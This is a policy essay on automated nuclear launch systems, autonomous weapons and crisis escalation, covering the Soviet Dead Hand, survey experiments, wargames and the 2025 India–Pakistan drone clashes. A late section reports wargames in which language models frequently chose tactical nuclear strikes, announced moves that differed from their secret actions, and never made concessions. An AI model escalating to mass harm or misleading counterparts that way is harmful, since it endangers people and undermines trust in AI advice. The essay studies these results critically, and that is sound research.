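Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, reconstructed a test from November 1984 by interviewing Russians who had designed and operated the system:

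1. The general staff sent a message to a radio station near Moscow. It contained part of the codes that unlock the missiles, so the station could now act without further orders.
2. Equipment at the station monitored two things, whether it had lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons had exploded nearby.
3. If both had happened, the equipment put together a launch order and sent it to a rocket that carried a radio transmitter instead of a warhead.
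4. The rocket launched itself and broadcast the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test range in Kamchatka.

In a real war, such rockets would have flown over all the Soviet missile fields for about half an hour, and the missiles below would have launched without any action by their crews.

Accounts differ on what people did between the start and the end of this sequence. Blair says that a small team at the station had to perform some mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz say that the system passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who could presumably have refused. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, report interviews in which General Andrian Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored a fully automatic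 trigger but stopped developing it because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several other former officials said that it had been ready for use in a crisis.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) relies on Soviet documents, which are better evidence than memories on this point. The documents show that in the 1980s officials discussed switching on an automatic mode in a crisis and telling the Americans about it. The leadership did not give the idea enough support, and the system never operated that way. If Podvig is right, someone in the chain of command would always have had to assess the situation before launching, although nobody outside Russia knows how much freedom that person had.

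The Soviet Union never tried to use the Dead Hand as a threat. It kept the system secret, which makes no sense if the purpose was to frighten an enemy. Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes the journalist Nicholas Thompson's explanation that the Soviets built it partly to deter themselves. Leaders who know that retaliation will follow even if they die have less reason to launch in a panic over a warning that might be false.

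### Petrov's alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Soviet early-warning satellites indicated several missile launches from the United States. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation, correctly decided that the alarm was false, and reported this to the command centre above him.

Podvig's description of Soviet procedure suggests that it is too strong to say, as people often do, that Petrov prevented a nuclear war. A confirmed alarm would have led to a conference call among the top leaders, who could then have issued a preliminary command that made a launch possible. The general staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before anyone ordered the launch itself. But 1983 was a very tense year, and frightened leaders might not have waited.

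The episode is still the standard objection to automatic launch, because software that relied on the satellite data would have reported an attack. The strength of the objection depends on what triggers the machine. The Dead Hand required someone to switch it on, then explosions, then a loss of contact with the leadership, and a satellite error can't produce the last two. A machine that fires as soon as its sensors indicate incoming missiles would have fired that night. Even so, RAND analysts listed a false indication from the Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an inadvertent nuclear war.

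Keeping an officer in the chain may not be enough either. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that a future officer in Petrov's position who has learned to trust an AI system may be less likely to suspect an error. The system's developers would also have to train it on simulated attacks, because there are no recordings of real ones.

### How British people reacted to a Russian doomsday machine

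Schwartz and Horowitz ran three survey experiments in Britain to test whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. All three put respondents in the position of the threatened state, which few experiments on delegated force do.

The scenario takes place in 2030. Russia, still under Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is obliged to help defend. Putin announces that Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. Schwartz and Horowitz chose Russia partly because, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, it has not publicly committed to keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons.

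In one version, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, Russian AI would make it, launching automatically if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

In Study 1, 800 British adults recruited through the survey platform Prolific in September 2023 each read one of the two versions, with about 400 in each group. On average, people who read that the computer would decide thought Russia was 12.3 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line than people who read that Putin would decide. They were also more reluctant to cross it, with 20% strongly opposed compared with 10.9% in the Putin group. Given the group sizes, the true gap in strong opposition is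 probably between 4 and 14 points. Still, between 42% and 47% of each group supported crossing the line.

The respondents also thought the machine was more likely to launch by mistake. Their estimate of the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon accidentally, even if NATO respected the line, rose by more than 13 points.

In February 2024, Schwartz and Horowitz ran Study 2 with about 1,060 more adults, this time without the sentences that said whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Russia could well build in a human override, so they thought the original wording might exaggerate the effect. When a machine would carry out the threat, people again found it more believable and thought an accident was more likely, but the drop in support for crossing the line was no longer statistically significant.

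For Study 3, in October 2024, the polling company YouGov presented the milder version of the scenario to 117 Members of Parliament. Each MP read both the automated and non-automated versions in random order, which gets more information from a small sample but also shows every MP what has changed. Support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower when the launch was automated, a net change of about ten MPs. But they found the automated threat no more believable, putting the chance of nuclear use at about 39% in both cases.

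| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 adults | Study 2: about 1,060 adults | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | up 12.3 points | up | no clear change |
| Willingness to cross the line | down | down, but could be chance | down 9 points |
| Chance of an accidental launch | up over 13 points | up | no clear change |

Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected the machine to make Russia seem more threatening and to increase support for military spending and for keeping Britain's nuclear weapons. In Study 1 it did none of these things. They suggest that the nuclear threat had already alarmed people so much that the machine could add little.

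*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the research, supports that explanation. Making a nuclear threat explicit had a larger effect than automating it. In Study 1, when Putin only warned NATO to stay away and did not mention nuclear weapons, 35% thought that Russia would probably use one if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56% after an explicit nuclear threat. Among MPs, the explicit threat raised opposition to crossing the line by 0.39 points on a seven-point scale, and automating it added another 0.18.

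### Why did the MPs back down?

Strangely, the MPs became more willing to give in to a threat they found no more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations.

One possible explanation is that the MPs were less sure of their estimates for a new technology, particularly since nobody can bargain with a computer, and so preferred the option that avoided the worst outcome. But someone who cares only about the expected loss should treat an uncertain estimate of 39% the same as a confident one. So if this explanation is right, the MPs either disliked uncertain odds for their own sake or feared a higher risk than they reported.

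The other possible explanation is that MPs thought a retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to an unprecedented doomsday machine. If so, automation can help a threat work by giving the victim an excuse to back down, but that excuse might stop working once such machines became familiar.

The MPs were not more convinced by the machine, and Schwartz and Horowitz suggest this is because MPs understand nuclear deterrence better than the public does, though they admit that the average MP is not a nuclear expert. The MPs may also have assumed that Russia would test the system before switching it on, which would explain why they did not expect more accidents.

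### What the target gains by giving in

A threat works only if giving in is safer than resisting. An accident-prone machine can therefore make a threat more frightening but less effective, because it might strike even if the adversary gives in.

Let *V* be what the target gains by resisting and *L* what it would lose in a nuclear strike. Let *p* be the chance of a nuclear strike if it resists, whether deliberate or accidental, and *q* the chance of an accidental strike if it gives in. Resisting is worth *V* − *pL*, and giving in is worth −*qL*. The target should therefore resist when

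*V* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

The right-hand side is the leverage a state gains by making the threat. Anything that raises *p* and *q* equally leaves the leverage unchanged.

In another made-up example, Belmark would again lose 1,000 points in a nuclear strike. While Ardania's leaders control their missiles, Belmark expects a 5% chance of a strike if Belmark lands on the island and a 1% chance if it stays away. Landing adds 4 percentage points to the risk, an expected loss of 40 points, so Belmark will land if the island is worth more than 40 points to it. Ardania then automates the launch, and the chances rise to 15% and 11%. Landing still adds 4 percentage points, so Belmark will still land if the island is worth more than 40 points. Automation has put both countries in far more danger without making Ardania's threat a stronger deterrent.

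Ardania does better if it switches the machine off once Belmark gives in. The chance of a strike after Belmark gives in then falls back to about 1%, so the difference in risk between landing and giving in becomes 14%, and Belmark will land only if the island is worth 140 points to it.

In Study 1, automation raised the perceived *p* by 12.3 points and the perceived *q* by slightly more than 13. By this calculation, automation gave Putin no extra leverage, yet people became more reluctant to cross the line. The MPs' average answers give the same result.

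| MPs' average estimate | Human launch | Automated launch |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line (*p*) | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Chance of accidental use if it doesn't (*q*) | 26.3% | 28.2% |
| Difference | 12.2 points | 10.9 points |

The fall in the difference is small enough to be due to chance. But these estimates don't explain why about a tenth of the MPs were more willing to retreat when the launch was automated.

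Respondents may have assumed that Russia would turn the machine off after a NATO retreat, so that the risk of an accident would last days rather than years. The surveys did not cover this. Some may also have considered only a deliberate launch when they answered the question about *p*. In that case, resisting would also carry the risk of an accident, and the machine would give Putin more leverage than the calculation suggests.

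Or voters and MPs may not have compared the two risks at all. They may care more about a nuclear strike that their government provokes by sending aircraft than about one caused by a Russian malfunction, because nobody would blame the government for the malfunction. In Study 1, the greater credibility of the automated threat explained only a little over a quarter of its effect on people's willingness to cross the line. The rest may have come from plain fear of a computer with nuclear weapons.

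Schwartz and Horowitz think that fear of accidents could help the state making the threat, because the target may back down to avoid one. The sum shows that backing down for this reason makes sense only if it makes an accident less likely. Ardania therefore needs a machine that it can't stop while Belmark is resisting but will certainly stop when Belmark gives in. If Belmark knows the machine has an off switch, it may expect Ardania to use the switch whether or not it gives in.

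### Would a rival believe that the machine is on?

The respondents didn't have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing about the machine, because intelligence agencies had told them it was switched on. A real government would have much less evidence. Former Soviet officials still disagreed in the 1990s about whether their own country had ever deployed an automatic trigger.

Testing the machine in view of the rival might not help much either. American intelligence tracked the two missiles that the Soviet Union launched 40 minutes apart in the 1984 exercise and took them for an ordinary test. A missile looks the same from a satellite whether a computer or a general launched it. The software would be better proof, but Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) note in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that no state is likely to show its code to an enemy who could search it for weaknesses.

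A rival also has good reason to suspect a bluff. Leaders dislike giving up control over whether their country survives, and an accidental launch would invite retaliation. Suppose the island is worth 50 points to Ardania's leaders, and a nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000 for either side. If the machine adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accidental war, Ardania's expected loss from it is 100 points, twice what the island is worth, even if Belmark gives in immediately. Ardania would therefore do better to announce the machine and secretly leave it off, or build in an override, and Belmark can work this out too.

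The effect would be smaller if the threatened side doubted that the machine was in control. If British ministers thought there was a one-in-three chance that the Russian system was on, and otherwise treated the threat as an ordinary one, the 12.3-point rise in Study 1 would fall to about 4 points. In Study 2, the scenario no longer said that a computer would have the final word, and the effect on willingness to back down became uncertain. This may hint at the same pattern, but the results of the two studies are close enough that chance could explain the change.

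Schwartz and Horowitz think a state's claim to have automated its threat could still be believed. AI has advanced so quickly that few people would doubt such a system could be built. A leader who was losing a war, or an autocrat who didn't trust the army to obey a launch order, might seem desperate enough to switch it on. Spies could confirm the claim. Announcing it publicly would also put the leader's reputation at stake, because a leader caught lying would find it harder to make the same threat again.

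They add that the rival needs only to think the machine might be on. That is true in principle, since a small chance of nuclear war is still terrible. But the surveys can't show how much effect a doubtful claim would have, because everyone who read about the machine also read that it was real. The two researchers call the effects "meaningful but modest", and large shares of both the public and the MPs did not change their minds.

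### Should the United States build one?

A few American strategists want the United States to have a Dead Hand. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argue that new weapons are leaving presidents too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach the country. Land-based missiles cut this to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched ones to about 15, and a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. An enemy who thought a surprise attack could prevent any American response might be tempted to try one.

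They considered other solutions, such as missiles that could survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when an attack seemed imminent, and placing weapons close enough to rivals to put them under the same time pressure. They thought each had serious drawbacks. They also admitted that AI fails often, and that a system can't learn nuclear war through practice, the way a program learns the board game Go.

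Under the system proposed in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024), a new president would go through a range of possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the closest matching response. In automatic mode, it would carry out that response itself. During a crisis, the president could switch to automatic mode and tell the enemy. Soviet officials discussed the same step in the 1980s, but their leaders did not adopt it.

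Critics quickly compared the plan to a doomsday machine. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019) summarised it as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin reject that description because the president would choose the responses in advance. But the software would still determine whether an attack was happening, which is what Petrov had to do in 1983.

They would guard against a false alarm by using several algorithms of different designs and calling in a human if the algorithms disagreed. The United States already checks satellite warnings against ground radar, which might well have exposed the Soviet error. Using different algorithms also helps, but they can make the same mistake if they have learned from the same simulated attacks.

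It is also unclear how much credibility the United States would gain. Even people who doubt nuclear threats are useful accept that a country would probably retaliate for a nuclear attack on its own territory. The British experiments tested a much less believable threat, a nuclear strike to protect a conquest, so they provide little support for automating a threat that rivals already believe. An American Dead Hand would add assurance that the country could still retaliate if its leadership died.

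Missiles that survive the first strike can provide much the same assurance. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening them instead, and *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their ability to strike back have less reason to take risks with AI. Lowther and McGiffin object that relying on surviving missiles means absorbing an attack and accepting many American deaths. However, a faster response would not stop the warheads already on their way. It would mainly save American missiles that might otherwise be destroyed in their silos.

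The risk of a false alarm would also undermine deterrence. Russia holds back because it expects restraint to keep it safe. If Russia thought an American computer might launch by mistake, restraint would protect it less, just as giving in protects Belmark less when Ardania's machine is prone to accidents.

The best argument for the Soviet system was that it let leaders wait out a doubtful warning, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack turned out to be real. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode gives up that advantage because it responds to signs of incoming weapons before anyone can be sure the weapons exist. A Dead Hand that waited for explosions and a loss of contact with the president would avoid Petrov's problem, but it would not save the missiles in their silos.

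## Does automation make crises start more easily or grow faster?

Few states will build a Dead Hand, but dozens already own armed drones, and software is doing more of the flying and aiming. These weapons could make crises more dangerous by leading governments to use force in disputes they would otherwise have left alone, or by letting a clash spread before anybody could stop it. One can happen without the other. In the experiments on lost aircraft, Americans were more willing to shoot down a drone than a crewed plane, but less inclined to retaliate for the loss of a drone.

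### Does bloodless force lower the bar?

Suppose Ardania's leaders have wanted for years to chase Belmark's fishing fleet away from the island. They have held back because a clash might kill Ardanian sailors, and they would have to explain the deaths to voters. If they can send armed robot boats instead, they no longer have that reason to hold back.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) applies this argument to war in general. When an aggressor sends soldiers, casualties among them make endless war politically impossible. Without those casualties, wars should become more frequent, which would harm global stability even if autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians than soldiers do.

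Economists call it moral hazard when people take bigger risks because they won't bear the consequences. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, describes several real incidents as examples of moral hazard. In 2023 a Russian fighter jet that was dumping fuel on an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea collided with it. The analyst Jonathan Panter thinks the Russian commanders probably expected no severe response, since no American lives were at risk. If so, they were right. The United States protested and kept flying drones there.

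Another case did escalate. In February 2018 an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel, which shot it down and bombed the Syrian airbase it had come from. Syria shot down one of the Israeli F-16s, Israel hit Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus, and Russia stepped in to end the exchange. Iran is very unlikely to have sent a crewed aircraft against Israel's air defences, so the drone probably made the first step easier. But the fighting grew sharply only after Syria shot down a crewed jet, as Lin-Greenberg's theory of restraint would predict.

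These cases can't show how much lower the bar has become. The essay covers incidents that turned into crises and leaves out the thousands of drone flights that didn't. No one can know how many of the same missions governments would have ordered with pilots.

### A model and a survey of Russians

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a doctoral dissertation submitted in 2023, uses a game-theoretic model, which works out what each side should do given what it expects from the other, to study two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. In the model, autonomous weapons can make war more likely by improving the attacker's chance of success, lowering the economic cost of war, or raising the political benefits of fighting.

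A much simpler version, with made-up numbers, shows how these three changes work. Belmark is thinking of invading a small country that Ardania has promised to protect. Let *p* be its chance of winning, *V* the value of the prize, *B* what its leaders gain politically from fighting, and *C* the cost of the war. Belmark should attack if

*pV* + *B* > *C*.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 points.

| What autonomous weapons change | Chance of winning | Political benefit | Cost of war | Belmark's expected gain |
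|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 5 | 50 | −5 |
| Belmark is more likely to win | 50% | 5 | 50 | +5 |
| War is cheaper | 40% | 5 | 40 | +5 |
| Leaders gain more from fighting | 40% | 15 | 50 | +5 |

Any one of the three changes is enough to start a war in this example, but only because Belmark was already close to attacking. If the war would originally have cost 80 points, attacking would still leave Belmark 5 points worse off even with all three changes. Ardania can also buy autonomous weapons, and if those weapons bring Belmark's chance of winning back down to 40%, the first change disappears. The dissertation likewise treats all three effects as marginal and none as guaranteed.

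It advises the United States to make its commitment to the third country more credible by developing technology that makes victory more likely and mobilisation cheaper, rather than technology that only makes fighting cheaper. Sterbenz and Trager, by contrast, think cheaper fighting itself makes a strong state's threats more credible.

The dissertation also measured public support among Russians who read about a proposed military intervention. Robotic technology made no significant difference to whether they supported it, and moral arguments had the most influence.

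This is hard to reconcile with the idea that voters hold leaders back mainly because they fear casualties. It also differs from CNAS's finding that Americans were more willing to send a drone than a crewed aircraft into disputed territory.

However, the two surveys asked about very different decisions. Sending one aircraft over a border is a small act, and the main concern is the risk to the pilot. A military intervention raises larger questions, such as whether the cause is just. So people may care about a pilot's safety when little else is at stake but give it less weight when deciding whether to go to war.

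Russia has kept fighting in Ukraine since 2022 despite enormous losses, so fear of casualties may restrain its government less than it restrains an American president. Russians living under wartime censorship may also hide their doubts about an intervention, whether soldiers or machines would do the fighting. And a small effect may exist even when a result is not statistically significant.

Americans may also be less casual about robotic force than they appear. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* notes that most experiments on such weapons survey only Americans and often describe the targets as terrorists, which may inflate approval. The terrorist descriptions can't explain the CNAS result, which concerned a territorial dispute, but Americans may be less willing to use autonomous weapons against another state than these experiments suggest.

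The argument that automation lowers the bar for using force is therefore better supported for small acts, like sending a drone across a border, than for full-scale wars. More small acts can still produce more crises, some of which grow.

### How could a clash outrun the people in charge?

In 2011 two booksellers on Amazon let software set their prices for a textbook about flies. One program kept its price at 99.8% of the competitor's, while the competitor's program kept its price 27% above the first seller's. Either rule would have been harmless on its own, but together they pushed the price above $23 million before anyone noticed.

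Weapons could do something similar. Suppose Ardania's drones answer every attack with 27% more force than they received, and Belmark's answer with almost exactly the force they received. After ten exchanges, each attack is more than ten times as heavy as the first. If officers approved one exchange a day, both governments would have over a week to notice the escalation. With software approving them, all ten exchanges might take an hour.

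Some constraints on real weapons don't apply to prices. Drones take time to fly, missile stocks run out, and a commander can limit how much force the software may use. But Ardania will be reluctant to set a low limit if it suspects that Belmark hasn't.

In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), the defence researcher Burgess Laird describes how speed could make a crisis more dangerous even before the first shot. A state that expects a sudden, powerful attack has a reason to strike first. Suppose Belmark would lose 30 points in a war that it started, 60 in a war that began with an Ardanian attack, and nothing if it waited and no attack came. Belmark should strike first only if it thinks an attack is more than 50% likely. Now suppose Ardania deploys fast autonomous swarms, and Belmark would lose 100 points if it waited and they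 attacked. Belmark should then strike first if it thinks an attack is more than 30% likely. Ardania can do the same calculation, so it has to worry that Belmark will strike first, which gives Ardania a reason to hurry as well.

Automated systems may also miss or misread signals. If Ardania halved its patrols to show that it wanted to talk, a Belmark admiral would probably notice and wonder why, but software designed to exploit every tactical opening might attack through the gap. Laird thinks such systems could also mistake a show of resolve for preparations to attack.

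Laird's most worrying example is set in the Baltics around 2030. Russia has invaded, and NATO uses autonomous swarms to suppress air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO regards this as an ordinary step in driving out the invaders. But Russia's nuclear forces rely on some of the same radars and command networks, so Moscow may think NATO is preparing to disarm it, and may consider using nuclear weapons while it still can. Crewed bombers would pose the same danger, but Laird argues that autonomous weapons would make the threat look more effective.

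Some players in the CSIS wargames were less worried about misread signals. They thought Purple's AI probably wouldn't mistake extra reconnaissance flights for the start of a war, because software that learns from past crises will have data on many reconnaissance flights and very few wars. This is reasonable for software that advises leaders, but it doesn't apply to a weapon that attacks whenever it detects an opening, because such a weapon doesn't predict whether a war is starting.

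The players' uncertainty about the rival's AI mattered more. The two groups behaved alike in the first round, but after Purple's heavy strikes in the third, those who knew how capable Purple's AI was chose limited strikes that left both sides a way out. Those who didn't know chose a significantly harsher conventional response, which they defended as "escalating to de-escalate". CSIS suggests that leaders may hit harder to compensate for uncertainty about a rival's algorithms.

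With only 29 players, this result is weak evidence. CSIS compared the two groups in about six ways and found one clear difference. If the groups were the same and the comparisons were independent, chance would produce at least one such difference about a quarter of the time.

### RAND's wargame

Yuna Wong and colleagues at RAND ran a wargame to find out whether making decisions at machine speed would cause a crisis to escalate just as fast. In their scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four countries had AI and autonomous systems.

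Before the game, the researchers had wondered whether robots might destroy one another without anybody caring. Some of the experiments on lost drones support that idea. But the game escalated until people died, and Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature". An exchange between machines may therefore stay calm only until it kills someone, and the players in this game could not prevent that.

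Wong says the machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. RAND attributes some of this inadvertent escalation to the speed of the autonomous systems. It also concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

Changing a weapon's level of autonomy, as the players did, is a dangerous way to show resolve. A rival can't see a software setting the way it can see a ship leave port, so it may learn of the change only when the weapon does something. The change also gives the weapon more freedom to start shooting, so Ardania could cause an accident without having deterred its rival.

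RAND reports that crewed systems may be better for deterrence, but also that replacing them with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. Both could be true if players judged a rival by its overall behaviour and gave some extra weight to people in harm's way.

The game helps identify what could happen, but it is a poor guide to how likely those outcomes are. Presumably no real autonomous weapons took part, so the designers or umpires had to decide what the machines would do. The finding that machines escalate unexpectedly therefore depends partly on their beliefs about machines.

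Experts in another tabletop exercise, run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, raised a similar concern about drones and uncrewed ships operating near Chinese ones (Breaking Defense, 2024). They thought the existing rules for avoiding collisions were inadequate for such craft. They recommended that the United States and its allies adopt safer procedures even if China refuses to, or agrees and then cheats, because an accident or an escalation driven by algorithms would hurt everyone.

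### Does AI advice make people misjudge a rival?

Most governments say they want people to stay in charge and use AI for advice. This helps only if those people notice when the advice is wrong. If Belmark's software labels an Ardanian airliner as a bomber, the officer on duty is the last person who can prevent Belmark from shooting it down.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to study how people use advice from an AI or a human analyst. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by looking at its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most of these ten, they then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI, and could change their answer. The recommendation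 was sometimes wrong, and the adviser was either extensively tested or still in training.

People with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most. The predicted chance that someone would change an answer after hearing from the AI was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to how beginners become overconfident once they know a little about a subject. But they counted every change of answer, including those that corrected a mistake, so their results don't show how often the AI misled people.

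A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), separated the two. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were the same age and had attended university.

Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of the rounds in which an AI advised them, compared with 9.0% for the civilians. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. Among rounds in which it was wrong, the estimates are about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested, but whether it was a human or an AI made little difference to them.

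Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the result, though they acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52%, barely better than guessing. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it in 2025.

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure looks too high. They analysed 1,592 civilian rounds, about the number you would expect if they had included every easy round with AI advice, even those in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer. In that case, someone who was already right and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

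Still, ignoring a correct machine can be as deadly as trusting a faulty one. In July 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The Forge blames the ship's automated combat system for identifying the plane as a fighter. Kahn and colleagues say the system was right and the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. The US Navy's inquiry supports Kahn and colleagues on the most important point, finding that the system recorded the plane climbing while sailors reported that it was diving.

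Iran's leaders treated the shootdown as deliberate, and Ayatollah Khomeini urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. But about two weeks later Iran accepted a ceasefire in its war with Iraq, and some historians think the shootdown helped persuade its leaders that the United States was about to join the war against them. If so, the accident worked as a threat because Iran's leaders thought it was deliberate.

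Recognising an aircraft is also much easier than judging what a rival government intends. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, argues that decision tools will be destabilising because they replace human empathy and intuition. Belmark needs both to work out whether Ardania is frightened or planning an attack. The aircraft experiments can't test this claim, because recognising an aircraft doesn't require empathy. But they do suggest that training can make people less gullible about the narrower tasks on which a crisis decision may depend.

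### What happens when language models play the leaders?

Researchers have also run wargames without human players. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

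Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and two of the three cases happened because the simulation randomly made a model's chosen move more severe. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

The circumstances strongly affected whether models used nuclear weapons. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in only 17% of the games without a deadline, but in every game with one. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a smaller simulation in which the models at first avoided war, even when one side was given more tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only after the researchers told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and let models write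 their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's games explains the different results.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for single decisions instead of whole games and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and actual use stayed below 2%. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a 2% chance of use in each turn would give only about a 28% chance over a game. The much higher rates in his games are probably partly due to the models facing an opponent that also kept escalating, although the two studies used different scenarios and mostly different models.

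The answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43% of cases. In otherwise identical scenarios, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States.

None of this shows how a human adversary would behave. A model has learned from text that includes a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, and it has no family who could die in an attack. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers for comparison. Payne cites an earlier study in which models acted more aggressively than national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, and argues that such simulations are useful only after researchers have calibrated them against human reasoning. League and Dawson agree that games between models reveal more about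 the models than about how people would fight.

The results would matter to Belmark if Ardania's leaders asked a model what to do. Belmark would then need to know which model they used, how they phrased the question and whether they took its advice, and it would probably know none of these.

### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In May 2025 India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought each other with large numbers of drones for the first time. Gunmen had killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir that it described as militant camps. Pakistan said the strikes had killed civilians and that it had shot down five Indian jets. India later admitted losing some aircraft.

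India then said that Pakistan had attacked Indian military sites overnight with drones and missiles. On 8 May India attacked Pakistani air defences, including some at Lahore, partly with Israeli-made drones that circle over an area before diving onto a target. Pakistan denied the overnight attack and accused India of new aggression. India reported another 300 to 400 Pakistani drones over 36 places the following night. On 10 May India fired missiles at Pakistani air bases, one of them close to the army's headquarters in Rawalpindi, and Pakistan attacked Indian bases. A ceasefire began that afternoon.

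There is some evidence that both sides treated drones as a lower step on the escalation ladder. India described its response on 8 May as "in the same domain with same intensity" as Pakistan's attack, which suggests it wanted to match Pakistan without going further. Drones let both countries show their publics that they were fighting back without sending pilots across the border. Both had good reason to avoid that, because Pakistan's capture of an Indian pilot in 2019 had nearly led to missile strikes. Each side also shot down many of the other's drones, and neither government treated its own losses as a reason to retaliate.

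On this reading, the drones contained the fighting by giving both governments a less dangerous alternative to an air battle for two days, while American and other diplomats pressed them to stop.

On the other reading, the drones kept the crisis going. After the first night, India could say that it had punished the militants and Pakistan could say that it had shot down Indian jets, so both might have stopped there. Instead, the drones spread the conflict to dozens of new places and shifted the targets from militant camps to air defences. Damaging those defences, or provoking them into revealing their positions, also makes it easier to follow up with missiles. India presented its strikes on the air bases as a response to Pakistani attacks that included drones.

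The second reading explains the sequence better, because the drone exchange preceded the most dangerous strikes of the conflict instead of replacing them. But this doesn't prove that the drones caused those strikes. Pakistan had promised to retaliate for 7 May, and without drones it might have sent jets or missiles sooner. The 2019 crisis involved hardly any drones and ended quickly, but it also began with a smaller Indian attack, and Pakistan was able to release a captured pilot as a gesture.

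The two governments also never agreed on who started the drone exchange. India called its drones a reply, and Pakistan called them an attack. A lower step on the escalation ladder helps contain a fight only if both sides agree on which step was taken, and that is harder when a government denies launching its drones.

As far as is publicly known, most of these drones had human operators or flew to points that people had chosen in advance, so the conflict is weak evidence about weapons that select their own targets. It does suggest that a rival will overlook some drone incursions. Hours after the ceasefire, India accused Pakistan of sending more drones over Kashmir, and Pakistan denied breaking the truce. The truce held, but it might not have if India had accused Pakistan of sending crewed jets.

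## Can a state convince a rival that a human is in control?

One night an uncrewed Ardanian boat rams a Belmark patrol boat near the island and injures three sailors. Ardania says its software misjudged the distance. Belmark wants to know whether an Ardanian officer steered the boat into the patrol boat, but it can't tell from what it can see. A boat that a person steers by radio and a boat that steers itself can have the same hull, antennas and gun. The difference is in the software, which an Ardanian technician could change between patrols.

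CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021) points out that a program that works exactly as designed can still do something its commander would never have wanted, because it keeps following its rules after the situation has changed. So even if Belmark accepts that no person steered the boat, it doesn't know whether the software failed or did what Ardania built it to do.

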